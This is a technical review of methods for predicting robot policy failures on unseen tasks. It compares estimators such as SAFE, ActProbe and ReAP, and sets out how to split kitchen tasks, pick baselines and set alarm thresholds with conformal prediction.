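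ActProbe did less well on a real robot. Its developers moved a predictor and its threshold from RoboCasa to a humanoid robot without further training, and recorded 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe classified 11 attempts correctly, SAFE-MLP five and STAC-Single one. Always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, whichever was better, would have been right at least 12 times, because each attempt either fails or succeeds. This was a hard test, since the robot and the objects were new and the predictor was also moving from simulation to the real world, but the result doesn't support using the predictor without retraining.

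The same developers also tested temporal-difference calibration, a newer way to train SAFE's networks. It trains the network to make consistent predictions from one moment to the next, instead of labelling every moment with the final outcome. This could plausibly reduce memorisation of starting scenes, but in these runs it brought no overall gain on unseen tasks. Both networks averaged an AUROC of 0.622 with it, compared with 0.624 for the ordinary SAFE-LSTM and 0.648 for the ordinary SAFE-MLP. It improved SAFE-LSTM's AUROC in three tests but lowered it from 0.731 to 0.624 in the fourth.

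### Predictors that look ahead

ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, uses the camera images instead of the policy's activations. One part estimates the risk in the current images. A second part predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements, then scores that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.770 in its main test with OpenVLA on LIBERO, and 0.677 on three withheld tasks. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds for the withheld tasks using other rollouts of those tasks, which favors ReAP because a robot asked to wipe for the first time has no such rollouts. However, the withheld tasks may have been harder than the average task in the main test, and the comparison includes no training-free score to check this.

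ReAP's lead over RND on the unseen tasks was small. RND reached 0.661, and the standard deviations over three runs were 0.07 for ReAP and 0.03 for RND. Liu and colleagues call the margin modest and say the learned features still depend on the training tasks.

Liu and colleagues also changed SAFE's training. Instead of labelling a whole failed rollout as failure, they used a target that rises steadily from 0 to 1, which makes the alarm come earlier. In the main test, this lowered SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. With its original labels, SAFE-MLP would have beaten ReAP on this measure, although its alarms came on average more than 90% of the way through a failed rollout. The change made sense because they cared most about early alarms, but their figures are a poor guide to how SAFE's original version performs on unseen tasks.

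*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses predictions of a movement's result. Its failure predictor relies on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on LIBERO's long tasks and 0.78 on household tasks that took more than 8,000 steps on average. These figures don't separate seen from unseen tasks, and they are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold level that gave the best result in cross-validation.

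Another team measured a lower figure for the same method on tasks withheld from training. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a related predictor to give feedback to a small policy while it learns. They compared it with five other predictors on withheld tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark.

| Predictor, on unseen tasks only | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first half | Balanced accuracy |
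|---|---|---|---|
| FIERCE | 0.822 | 0.693 | 0.648 |
| Foresight | 0.807 | 0.645 | 0.637 |
| RND | 0.763 | 0.652 | 0.616 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.733 | 0.577 | 0.571 |

These numbers don't include results on seen tasks, so they can't show how much accuracy the predictors lose. Tan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the SAFE-LSTM figures when they reran it, so that row is doubtful. The difference between the first two columns matters for a kitchen robot because much of the accuracy on new tasks comes from the second half of a rollout, when the robot may already have dropped a can.

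### Do failures in different tasks look alike to the policy?

SAFE attributes its results to a pattern in the policy's activations that failures on different tasks share. It maps the activation vectors from π0-FAST, one of the policies it studies, so that similar vectors sit close together. Vectors from failing rollouts gather in one region, which SAFE calls the "failure zone", even when they come from different LIBERO tasks. In one example, a rollout enters this region after the robot drops a pot. If failures on every kind of task share such a region, a predictor that has learned it from cans and drawers could also recognise trouble with wiping.

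ActProbe argues instead that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small predictor learns the scenes of its training tasks and does badly on other tasks.

The map is weaker evidence than it first appears. SAFE notes that π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO in one way, with its movements becoming unstable and the arm ending up in odd positions out of the camera's view. That probably looks much the same whatever the task, but it looks nothing like a robot smoothly spreading the milk across the counter. The failures of OpenVLA, which tends to freeze or shake in place, formed many small groups instead of one region. With the real arm, successes and failures weren't clearly separate on the map.

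A clear failure zone also doesn't predict how well accuracy carries over to unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell by 0.10 with π0-FAST, which had a clear zone, but didn't fall with OpenVLA, which had no single zone. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was still higher with π0-FAST (0.804) than with OpenVLA (0.735), so a shared way of failing may make failures easier to detect overall.

ActProbe presents better evidence that predictors overfit than that scene appearance is the cause. The test that comes closest to examining the cause added the position and velocity of the robot's hand to the predictor's inputs. On seen tasks, this made little difference in two comparisons and lowered AUROC by 0.03 in the third. On unseen tasks, it lowered AUROC from 0.730 to 0.626 with OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 with GR00T, and changed nothing with π0. This fits the idea that a predictor can learn where things happen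 in its training tasks. But the test used an early version of the predictor, and the OpenVLA positions were estimated from the commanded movements. It also didn't involve the policy's activations, which the argument is about.

Liu and colleagues, who are not part of the dispute, provide some support. Successes and failures showed little separation on their map of OpenVLA's activations. The map of ReAP's learned features showed a clearer region of failures, but this is expected on ReAP's training tasks because it trained on labelled failures.

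The overfitting could come from the number of inputs rather than from the scene. In Liu and colleagues' version of SAFE, an OpenVLA vector has 4,096 numbers, so a network with 256 units in its first layer has over a million weights in that layer alone. SAFE's LIBERO training set has only about 210 rollouts. ActProbe has about 24,000 weights in total. One way to test whether the scene is the problem would be to keep the task the same, change the background and furniture, and check whether predictors that use activations lose more accuracy than ActProbe does. The ActProbe paper reports no such test.

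Every team also ran its rivals' methods itself. SAFE's developers searched for good settings for each method, whereas ActProbe's developers used SAFE's default settings. In all four papers that compare several predictors on unseen tasks, the team's own predictor has the best overall result. This can happen without cheating, because people naturally choose tests that suit the problem they set out to solve. Still, small leads deserve little trust until an independent team compares the methods on the same rollouts.

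Both sides may be partly right, at different points in a rollout. With the π0 policy on LIBERO, SAFE-LSTM lost 0.06 in its developers' test but 0.19 in the first-quarter test. Early in a rollout, a predictor has little information beyond the task, the scene and the starting positions, and what it has learned about those doesn't transfer well to new tasks. Later, the arm may freeze, shake or miss its grasp, and those signs are more similar across tasks. The two tests also used different splits and settings, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, a predictor based on activations could still stop a robot that is struggling with a new task, but it would be much less useful for deciding near the start whether to let the robot continue.

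## How should tasks be divided so that the held-out part exposes the weakness?

*SAFE* picked its unseen tasks at random. In a kitchen, a random draw could withhold "put the Sprite in the drawer" and leave "put the Coke in the drawer" in the training data. The Sprite task would then be an easy test, and doing well on it would not show how the estimator handles wiping up milk. To find out, a laboratory has to decide which tasks belong together before it trains anything. Researchers who work on language, maps and molecules face the same problem, and a robot laboratory can borrow most of their procedure.

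### Begin with the claim

The laboratory should first write down a claim that the results could contradict. For the kitchen robot, it might claim that the risk score still ranks failures above successes when the user asks for a skill the estimator never trained on. A more modest claim would be only that the score works for new brands of drink. These claims need different held-out tasks, and a laboratory that chooses its claim after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits.

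A written claim also guards against a test that is too hard. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program that keeps similar molecules or proteins on the same side of a split. They warn that such a split understates a model's performance if the model will mostly be used on data like its training data. For example, if a robot's owner will only ask it for drinks, the test shouldn't include wiping.

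### Describe the tasks and merge the copies

Next, the laboratory labels every task by verb, objects, relation, scene, goal and type of ambiguity.

| Request | Verb | Objects | Relation | Scene | Goal | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the Coke" | bring | Coke | to the user | counter | have a drink | none |
| "Give me something to drink" | bring | Coke or Sprite | to the user | counter | have a drink | which object |
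| "Put the Coke in the drawer" | put | Coke | inside | counter, two drawers | store | which place |
| "Wipe up the milk" | wipe | cloth, milk | off a surface | counter | clean | none |

The labels are necessary because wording is a poor guide to overlap. The top two requests share only one word but have nearly the same labels.

Language researchers can sometimes get labels without annotating by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated 239,357 questions from a set of rules and recorded which rules produced each one. Requests from real users come with no such record, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes its labels from a formal version of each question, in which "longest" and "river" are parts and longest(river) is their combination. Labels for robot tasks could similarly come from the robot's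 plan, which has steps such as put(Coke, drawer). People would still have to label the goal and the ambiguity, preferably with two people working independently and without seeing the estimator's scores.

The laboratory then merges near-duplicates. "Fetch the Coke" and "bring me the Coke" are one task in two wordings, so all their rollouts should go on the same side of the split. The clear and ambiguous versions of one request should also stay together. Merging matters most for requests generated from templates, because a random split can put the same sentence on both sides. Keysers and colleagues used each question pattern with at most one set of names, although swapping names would have let them enlarge their dataset almost without limit. By the same reasoning, 200 requests from ten templates are closer to ten tasks than to 200.

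### Keep whole families on one side

Removing duplicate tasks still leaves closely related tasks, so the laboratory should assign each task family entirely to either the training set or the held-out set. In the general technique, called grouped cross-validation, researchers withhold one group at a time, train on the others, and average the results.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, show that withholding data in groups can reveal larger errors than withholding points at random. They simulated an environmental quantity across Europe, with values between 0 and 1, so that they would know its true value everywhere. They trained a model on 500 points in clusters of ten. The typical error was 0.021 when they withheld random points and 0.039 when they withheld whole clusters.

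Both figures were roughly right, but for different regions. The actual error was 0.024 in the region close enough to the training points for the random figure to apply, and 0.043 in the considerably larger region that the cluster figure covers. Similarly, a robot estimator's AUROC from a random split may be accurate for the Sprite but misleading for wiping.

Tasks can also be related in more than one way. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026) used several different splits of the same dataset to retrain four models that predict whether an enzyme interacts with a small molecule.

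| What the split kept apart | Best AUROC of the four models |
|---|---|
| Very similar enzymes (the usual split) | 0.955 |
| Clusters of similar enzymes | 0.912 |
| Identical small molecules | 0.792 |
| Clusters of similar small molecules | 0.561 |
| Clusters of both | 0.545 |

Separating the enzymes between training and test data lowered performance only slightly, because the same small molecules still appeared in both. Separating identical molecules lowered it more, and when similar molecules were separated as well, the models did little better than guessing. The test cases differ between rows, so some of the decline could come from harder cases, but probably not the whole fall from 0.792 to 0.561.

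In kitchen tasks, verbs correspond to the enzymes and objects to the molecules. Withholding the Sprite while training on the Coke resembles the split by identical molecules. Withholding every wiping task but keeping the cloth and the milk in training resembles the split by enzymes, and the estimator may still do well by recognising the objects.

Separating tasks by verb and object at once leaves fewer of them for training and testing. Suppose a laboratory has 27 tasks, made from three verbs and nine objects, and withholds one verb and three objects. Only three tasks are new in both respects, and 12 are old in both. The other 12 mix a new verb with an old object or the reverse. DataSAIL discards these mixed tasks, but a robot laboratory could keep them out of training and report results for each kind separately, which would show whether new verbs or new objects cause more trouble.

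DataSAIL looks for the split with the least leakage, which it defines as the total similarity of all pairs of items on different sides. A low total can still include a pair of nearly identical tasks. With 30 training tasks, 10 test tasks and an average similarity of 0.2, the 300 pairs add up to 60. Raising the similarity of one pair to 1 increases the total by only about 1%, even though the estimator has then practically been trained on that test task. The laboratory should therefore also list the most similar training task for every held-out task.

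People can sort 40 tasks by hand. *Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) compares splits made by the program DataSAIL with splits that other researchers had published. DataSAIL's splits leaked less on every dataset except PINDER, a collection of protein pairs, where leakage was 0.0068 for the published split and 0.0140 for DataSAIL's.

DataSAIL can also balance outcomes between the two sides of a split, which is necessary in robot tests too. If the robot fails most of the drawer tasks and the laboratory puts all the drawer tasks on one side, the other side may have too few failures to test the uncertainty estimator.

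### Measure distance without the estimator

The laboratory should grade each held-out task as near, middle or far, because an average over all of them would hide where the estimator stops working. Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index is a useful model:

DI = d / d̄

Here d is the distance from a new point to the nearest training point, and d̄ is the average distance between training points. In their example, the new point is 2.46 from the nearest training point and the training points are 2.29 apart on average, so the index is 1.07.

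Meyer and Pebesma weight each variable by its importance in the trained model. That would be circular when testing an estimator. If the score came from random network distillation, and the network rated a metal bowl in a microwave as familiar, the task would count as near and the blind spot would never show up among the far tasks. Meyer and Pebesma also allow experts to set the weights in advance, which suits this purpose better.

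For the kitchen tasks, the laboratory could measure a task's distance from the training set by comparing it with the most similar training task. A different verb or goal would add 2 points, and a different object, relation, scene or type of ambiguity would add 1 point, or half a point for another object of the same kind.

| Held-out task | Most similar training task | Distance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
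| Put the Sprite in the drawer | Put the Coke in the drawer | ½ | near |
| Put the Coke in the drawer | Put the apple in the drawer | 1 | middle |
| Wipe the counter with the cloth | Bring me the cloth | 5 | far |

In this scheme, near means below 1, middle means 1 to 3, and far means above 3. The weights and limits are judgements, so the laboratory should fix them before the test and check whether its conclusions still hold with equal weights. Meyer and Pebesma concede that no formal statistical argument supports their own weighting.

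"The same kind" needs to be defined with particular care. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl should count as different kinds if the task involves a microwave, because the material matters there. Joeres and colleagues make the same point about molecules, arguing that the similarity measure has to fit the type of generalisation being tested.

The distance to the nearest training task also does not reflect how many other training tasks are close by. A single wiping task in training would greatly reduce this distance for every other wiping task, even if the estimator had learned little from it. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that calculates the local density of training data alongside the index. A robot laboratory could similarly count the training tasks within each grade.

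Meyer and Pebesma use the index to mark an "area of applicability", where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They measure how far each training point is from the nearest point outside its own group, and set the limit so that 95% of these distances fall within it. (*waywiser* (2023) describes a later version that sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.) Across 972 simulations, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one simulation, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the error on new data was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

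Robots probably won't show such a clean boundary. The simulated quantity depended entirely on the variables in the model, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error when prediction is harder. But robot studies can easily report each result together with the distances it covers. An owner learns much more from an AUROC of 0.85 "on tasks up to distance 1" than from 0.85 alone.

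### Tune on a third group

Developers should choose thresholds and other settings using tasks outside both the training and test groups, since tuning on the test tasks can raise the test score without improving the estimator.

The tuning tasks shouldn't be new in the same way as the test tasks. Keysers and colleagues advise tuning on a random split when the aim is to find out how a model handles an unknown kind of test. Otherwise, they argue, the settings contain information about the test.

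For the kitchen robot, a reasonable compromise is to tune on a different new family, such as heating, when the test families are wiping and pouring. Tuning only on near tasks might favour settings that reward memorising. Tuning on heating at least favours settings that work on something new, without revealing anything about wiping. This test is slightly easier than one with a random tuning split, so the report should mention it.

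After tuning, the laboratory freezes everything and runs the test on the held-out tasks once. If the laboratory changes the estimator because of the result, those tasks have become tuning tasks, and the next version needs new held-out tasks.

### New to the policy or new to the estimator?

Because the policy and the estimator have separate training sets, the laboratory should cross the two, here with wiping as the example.

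| | Estimator trained on wiping rollouts | Estimator not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trained to wipe** | Does the estimator work at all? | Can it recognise a skilled policy's mistakes at a task it doesn't know? |
| **Policy not trained to wipe** | Can it learn the robot's limits from recorded failures? | Can it handle a request that nobody prepared for? |

The LIBERO tests in *SAFE* belong in the top right, and its real-arm tests come closest to the bottom right. Accuracy fell much more on the real arm, but the two experiments also used different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the policy's lack of training.

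Using the same wiping tasks in all four cells would remove that problem. The laboratory would train one policy with wiping demonstrations and one without, and record both trying to wipe. For each policy, it would then train two estimators, one with some of the wiping rollouts and one with none, and test both on the remaining rollouts. Training the two policies would take far more resources than training the four small estimators.

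Suppose leaving the wiping rollouts out of the estimator's training data lowers AUROC by 0.03 when the policy has trained on wiping and by 0.20 when it hasn't. The estimator can then transfer to new tasks, but only if the policy has trained on them. Its developers could recommend it for those tasks and would need another safeguard for the rest. If AUROC fell by 0.20 in both cases, the problem would be the estimator's own training tasks, and the obvious remedy would be to collect rollouts of more kinds of task.

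The policies will also fail at different rates. According to *SAFE*, VLA models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of seen tasks and 30% to 60% of unseen ones. A threshold that suits the trained policy may therefore be badly wrong for the untrained one, even if the AUROC is the same.

### Familiar or novel, easy or hard

New tasks are usually harder, so an estimator that measures only novelty can pass a test of failure prediction. Suppose half the attempts are at familiar tasks, where the robot succeeds 90% of the time, and half are at novel tasks, where it fails 90% of the time. An estimator that only separates novel tasks from familiar ones would then predict failure with an AUROC of 0.90.

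A fair test also needs novel tasks that are easy and familiar tasks that are hard.

| | Easy for the robot | Hard for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the estimator** | Bring the Coke | Open the drawer, which sticks |
| **Novel to the estimator** | Wipe dry crumbs off the table | Wipe sticky sauce off the stove |

If every cell has the same number of attempts and the success rates stay at 90% and 10%, the AUROC of the novelty-only score falls to 0.50. The crumbs task exposes blanket alarms, since the estimator would stop the robot from doing something it can do. The drawer task exposes false confidence, since the estimator would approve something the robot usually fails at.

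The laboratory has to test how difficult each task is, since people are poor judges of what is easy for a robot. It could run each candidate task ten times with the estimator switched off, and call the task easy after at least eight successes and hard after four or fewer. It must keep these pilot rollouts out of training and tuning. It should also keep them out of the final test, because a task may have looked easy partly through luck, and new attempts will correct for that.

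For clarity scores, the test should cross familiarity with ambiguity instead of difficulty. It could include "Kindly convey the Coke to my person", which is unusual but clear, and "Bring me the Coke", which is familiar but ambiguous when there is a regular can and a diet one on the counter.

### Forty kitchen tasks, divided three ways

A laboratory might use tasks involving nine objects: three drinks (Coke, Sprite, Red Bull), three foods (apple, orange, rice chips) and three cleaning items (sponge, cloth, brush).

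| Family | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bring | bring each of the nine objects to the user | 9 |
| Store | put each of the nine objects in the drawer | 9 |
| Throw away | put each of the nine objects in the right bin | 9 |
| Open and close | open the drawer, close the drawer, open the microwave | 3 |
| Heat | soup in a plastic bowl, rice in a glass bowl, leftovers in a metal bowl | 3 |
| Pour | water into a glass, milk into a mug, sauce into a pan | 3 |
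| Wipe | milk off the counter, crumbs off the table, sauce off the stove, "clean that up" | 4 |

The three heating tasks are for tuning, which leaves 37. The laboratory can divide these at random, by combination or by family.

| Split | Held out | Left for training | How an estimator could do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 tasks drawn by lot | 28 | Remember how similar tasks went |
| By combination | storing drinks, throwing away food, bringing cleaning things (9 tasks) | 28 | Put together what it knows about each verb and each object |
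| By family | all wiping and pouring (7 tasks) | 30 | Recognise signs of trouble that many tasks share |

The random split hardly tests novelty. If "put the Sprite in the drawer" is among the nine held-out tasks, there is about a 96% chance that training still includes putting another drink in the drawer. If a wiping task is held out, there is a 99% chance that training includes another one. A random draw would hold out all four wiping tasks only about once in 500 times.

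The split by combination keeps every verb and every object in training but withholds certain pairings. This can reveal failures that can't be predicted from either part alone. The robot may be good at carrying cans and at putting apples in the drawer, yet fail to put cans in the drawer because they are too tall to stand in it. An estimator that adds the risk of "can" to the risk of "drawer" would give these attempts a low risk score. With a random split, the estimator would probably have trained on a can that didn't fit, so the test wouldn't expose this weakness.

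Keysers and colleagues developed a general version of this split for language. They call the parts atoms and their combinations compounds, and look for a split in which atoms are about equally common on both sides while compounds differ as much as possible. If p is a compound's share of the training data and q its share of the test data, the compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 · q^0.9

and runs from 0 (the same compounds in the same proportions) to 1 (none in common). Atom divergence has the same form, with both exponents at 0.5. The unequal exponents make the presence of a compound in training count for much more than its frequency. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test. If one of them is missing from training, D is 0.46. If it makes up just 1% of the training data, D drops to 0.13.

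On their questions, three types of neural network reached 97% to 99% accuracy when the data was split at random. When the split held atom divergence at 0.02 and compound divergence at about 0.7, accuracy fell to between 15% and 19%, even with about 96,000 training examples. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the method beyond text and requires an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6.

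For the 27 kitchen tasks that pair a verb with one of the nine objects, the combination split has an atom divergence of 0. If a compound is a verb with a kind of object, such as storing drinks, this split has a compound divergence of 1, while withholding one object from each of the nine pairings of verb and kind would give 0. If a compound is a verb with a particular object, such as storing the Sprite, both splits have a compound divergence of 1, because every task is its own compound. Compound divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the laboratory also reports how it labelled the tasks.

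A high divergence does not guarantee a hard test either. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small language models to translate simple commands into action sequences. When they increased the number of different verbs or sentence structures in the training data but kept the amount of data roughly constant, accuracy on a new verb or structure rose from at most about 3% to between 60% and 90%. Compound divergence rose too, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as divergence rose. The results probably differ because Keysers and colleagues divided one fixed collection in different ways, while Moisio and colleagues changed what the models trained on.

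This suggests that a robot laboratory with a budget of 600 rollouts might do better to collect 20 from each of 30 tasks than 60 from each of ten. That is only a guess, because an artificial command language is very different from physical tasks in a kitchen. But it is a good reason to report the number of training families beside every result on new families.

The split by family is the hardest of the three, and the only one that covers the milk example. Suppose an estimator's AUROC is 0.85 on the random split, 0.82 on the split by combination and 0.58 on the split by family. Its developers could then claim that it works on new pairings of known skills and objects, but not that it works on new skills.

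Using three separate splits requires training three estimators, which makes the results harder to compare. The laboratory can avoid this with a single training set. It withholds the nine combination tasks as the middle group, all wiping and pouring as the far group, and one more task from each of the six remaining pairings as the near group. The drawback is that only 15 tasks remain for training, and the estimator may do worse simply because it was trained on fewer tasks. The laboratory can partly make up for this by repeating the experiment with other pairings withheld. Three rounds are enough to test all nine pairings.

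### Has the language model already seen the task?

Many estimators get their inputs from a large pretrained model, the backbone. Its training data are usually not public and may well include descriptions of wiping up milk, so a sceptic could say that no task is really held out.

The backbone's pretraining affects what a test can show. Moisio and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which pretrained language models handled sentence structures that small models trained from scratch fail on, apparently because those structures were in the pretraining data. A good result on wiping might similarly depend on the backbone's pretraining data, and wouldn't prove that the estimator's own training generalises.

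That distinction hardly matters to the owner, because the backbone comes with the robot, and any training it had on wiping will help as much in the owner's kitchen as in the laboratory. The test misleads only if the backbone's training covered the test tasks better than it covered ordinary users' requests. The main danger is published material, since a backbone may have been trained on a well-known benchmark's instructions or on a public dataset that labels each request as clear or ambiguous.

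Success and failure labels are safer, because pretraining data can't contain the outcomes of rollouts recorded after the backbone's release. For clarity scores, the laboratory can write its held-out requests after the release and keep them offline. It can also compare the estimator's performance on matched sets of published and newly written requests with similar labels. If the estimator does much better on the published requests, contamination is a likely cause. If it does about equally well on both, the backbone's undisclosed data are probably not a serious problem for this test. In either case, the laboratory should claim only that the tasks are "new to the estimator", and make separate statements about the policy and the backbone.

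### What if the robot fails at every far task?

A robot that has never wiped anything may fail every attempt at all four wiping tasks. AUROC is then undefined, as it was for Mahato and Ren in the condition where the policy never failed.

The best remedy is to make some of the far tasks easier without making them familiar. The robot could start with the cloth already in its gripper, or wipe a small dry patch instead of a puddle. Pilot attempts will show which versions produce both successes and failures. If none do, the laboratory can still report how often the estimator raised an alarm, but it can't claim that the estimator distinguishes good wiping from bad.

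The test should also include tasks at which the robot nearly always succeeds. *SAFE* reasonably excluded one such task because its goal was to detect failures. But an easy new task is among the most useful for testing for blanket alarms, because almost every alarm on it is false.

### Novelty that no split contains

However carefully a laboratory chooses its task families, someone will ask the robot to do something outside all of them. The six labels also leave out conditions such as a wet floor or a child standing next to the stove, so a split based on them can't test for either.

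A finite test can still support a rule for requests it doesn't cover. Meyer and Pebesma recommend treating predictions outside the area of applicability with extreme care or leaving them out. The kitchen robot could apply a similar rule by comparing each request with a list of tested tasks. If the distance is greater than any at which the estimator performed acceptably, the robot asks for help, whatever the risk score. The check is crude, and the robot will sometimes ask for help with tasks it could have done. But the check doesn't rely on the risk score, so it still works when the estimator is wrongly confident.

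## What should be measured on the held-out tasks, and how many tasks are needed?

Fifty rollouts of a robot wiping up milk can show quite precisely how well an uncertainty estimator works on wiping, but they cover only one new task and are no evidence about pouring. Evidence for a claim about new tasks should therefore be counted in tasks, not rollouts. This affects how a laboratory should score an estimator, what the estimator's alarm threshold can guarantee, and how many tasks the laboratory has to test.

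### Ranking attempts within each task

Pooled AUROC compares attempts at all tasks together, so an estimator can reach 0.90 even if its scores depend only on which task the robot is doing. The laboratory should therefore also report within-task AUROC. It should give every held-out task equal weight and report near, middle and far tasks separately, because good results on near tasks can hide chance-level results on far ones.

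A task with only successes or only failures has no within-task AUROC. The laboratory has to leave it out of the average, but it should report how many such tasks there were. If the robot successfully wipes up dry crumbs in all ten attempts and the estimator raises an alarm every time, the task is left out of the average AUROC, and the estimator's errors appear only in the count of false alarms.

CURE's score needs a different comparison, because it is the same for every attempt with the same request, objects and plan. The laboratory can correlate the score with the failure rate across held-out tasks. Each task contributes one data point, however many rollouts it has. With four tasks, a useless score would rank them perfectly by failure rate one time in 24. With ten tasks, the rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely by chance.

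### Simple scores to beat

A trained estimator is worth its cost only if it beats much simpler scores on the same held-out tasks.

One baseline uses only task identity and gives every attempt at a task the same risk, equal to that task's failure rate. An estimator doesn't have this rate for a new task, so the baseline shows how much an estimator could gain just from knowing how hard each task is. The rate should come from the pilot attempts used to grade the tasks as easy or hard. Calculating it for each attempt from the other test attempts would distort the result. For example, if five of ten attempts at a task fail, each failed attempt gets a risk of 4/9 and each successful one gets 5/9. Every success then looks riskier than every failure, so the within-task AUROC is 0.

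A nearest-neighbour score looks up the most similar recorded cases. *SAFE* includes a version that stores the policy's activations from successful and failed rollouts and checks which group a new activation is closer to. On the real arm's unseen tasks, the better of two such scores had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.642 for SAFE-MLP and 0.587 for SAFE-LSTM. In simulation, the better one reached 0.739 and SAFE-MLP 0.780. SAFE-MLP therefore improved on looking up similar cases by about 0.04, which is much less than its margin over chance (0.5).

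Getting a stated confidence from the planner takes one extra question. This baseline did poorly in Yin and colleagues' kitchen test, but newer language models may do better, so a laboratory should rerun it with the planner it uses. For a policy that outputs movements instead of words, the closest equivalent is the probability it assigns to its own output. Four scores of this kind had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.54 on the real arm's unseen tasks.

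Finally, the laboratory should include a score that needs no failure data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that detect inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress without failure data or supervision for each task. Such scores can be hard to beat. In two of the four simulated tests in *SAFE*, a score based on the policy's own actions had a higher AUROC on unseen tasks than either SAFE network, though only by 0.01 and 0.02. Both scores required sampling ten actions at each step, which made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower at generating actions.

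Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, score uncertainty by how much several copies of a policy disagree. Their policies turn random noise into a movement in small steps. At each step, the score compares the directions in which the copies would move, giving later steps more weight. They report that it detects failures 8 percentage points more accurately than existing methods. The score needs no recorded failures, but it does require training and running the extra copies.

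### Probabilities and alarms

Neither kind of AUROC shows whether a risk of 0.3 means that the robot fails three times in ten. This has to be checked on each task separately, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. Suppose the robot fails 90% of the time at wiping sauce off the stove and 10% of the time at wiping up crumbs, and the estimator always outputs 0.5. If the robot attempts each task equally often, the average risk is right, but the estimate is off by 0.4 on each task.

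The laboratory should therefore compare average risk with the failure rate separately for each held-out task, and then average the gaps. A small gap may be noise. If the robot attempts each task ten times and tends to fail half the time, even a perfect estimator would have an average gap of about 0.12.

False alarms should be counted per successful rollout. If an estimator had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 300 independent moments, 95% of successful rollouts would contain at least one. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring moments are usually similar, but the owner could still learn little from the 1% about how often the robot will stop. Liu and colleagues tried setting a separate threshold for each moment instead of one curve for the whole rollout. The part of ReAP that scores the current image then raised alarms earlier, but its balanced accuracy with the OpenVLA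 policy fell from 0.744 to 0.618.

An alarm can also come too late to help. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when a person would have stepped in. They also calculate how likely a failure is once the alarm has sounded. This probability depends heavily on how hard the task is. If an estimator catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm in 15% of successes, 37% of its alarms are correct when 10% of attempts fail, and 89% are correct when 60% fail. Rollouts collected to give equal numbers of successes and failures, as in the real-arm test in *SAFE*, can't directly show what share of alarms would be correct in normal use, so the laboratory also needs each task's natural failure rate.

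### Reading the results together

The next table shows what different kinds of estimator might produce on far tasks. The numbers are invented.

| What the estimator does on far tasks | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Successes with an alarm | Failures with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises which tasks are hard | 0.85 | 0.51 | 20% | 75% |
| Raises an alarm at anything new | 0.55 | 0.52 | 95% | 97% |
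| Trusts anything new | 0.55 | 0.52 | 3% | 5% |
| Recognises attempts that are going wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 | 12% | 65% |

Only the bottom row shows real transfer of failure detection to new tasks. An estimator with the top row's results is still useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but not for stopping an attempt that has started to go wrong. The middle rows have identical AUROCs, although one robot would constantly ask its owner for help and the other almost never would.

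### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases instead of by judgement. Ren and colleagues use a version of it in their planner, KnowNo, where the robot chooses among several written plans. Suppose the developers have nine past requests and want the right plan to pass the threshold at least 80% of the time.

1. For each request, a person marks the right plan.
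2. The developers look up the probability that the language model gave to that plan. Say the nine values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.21 and 0.05.
3. They subtract each value from 1, so that a high number means the model was wrong or unsure. The results run from 0.05 to 0.95.
4. They take the number in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest, where N is the number of requests and ε is the allowed error rate. Here that is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉, or the eighth number, which is 0.79.
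5. For a new request, the robot keeps every plan with a probability of at least 1 − 0.79, or 0.21. If it keeps more than one, it asks.

If the new request is drawn the same way as the other nine, its number is equally likely to land in any of ten positions among theirs. In eight of those positions, the number is no higher than 0.79, so the robot keeps the right plan at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, though the robot then keeps more plans and asks more often.

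This becomes a guarantee about completed tasks if the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen plan.

The 80% is an average over many possible sets of past requests, and the rate for a particular set may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 scenarios and set a higher target, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% requires a target of about 89%.

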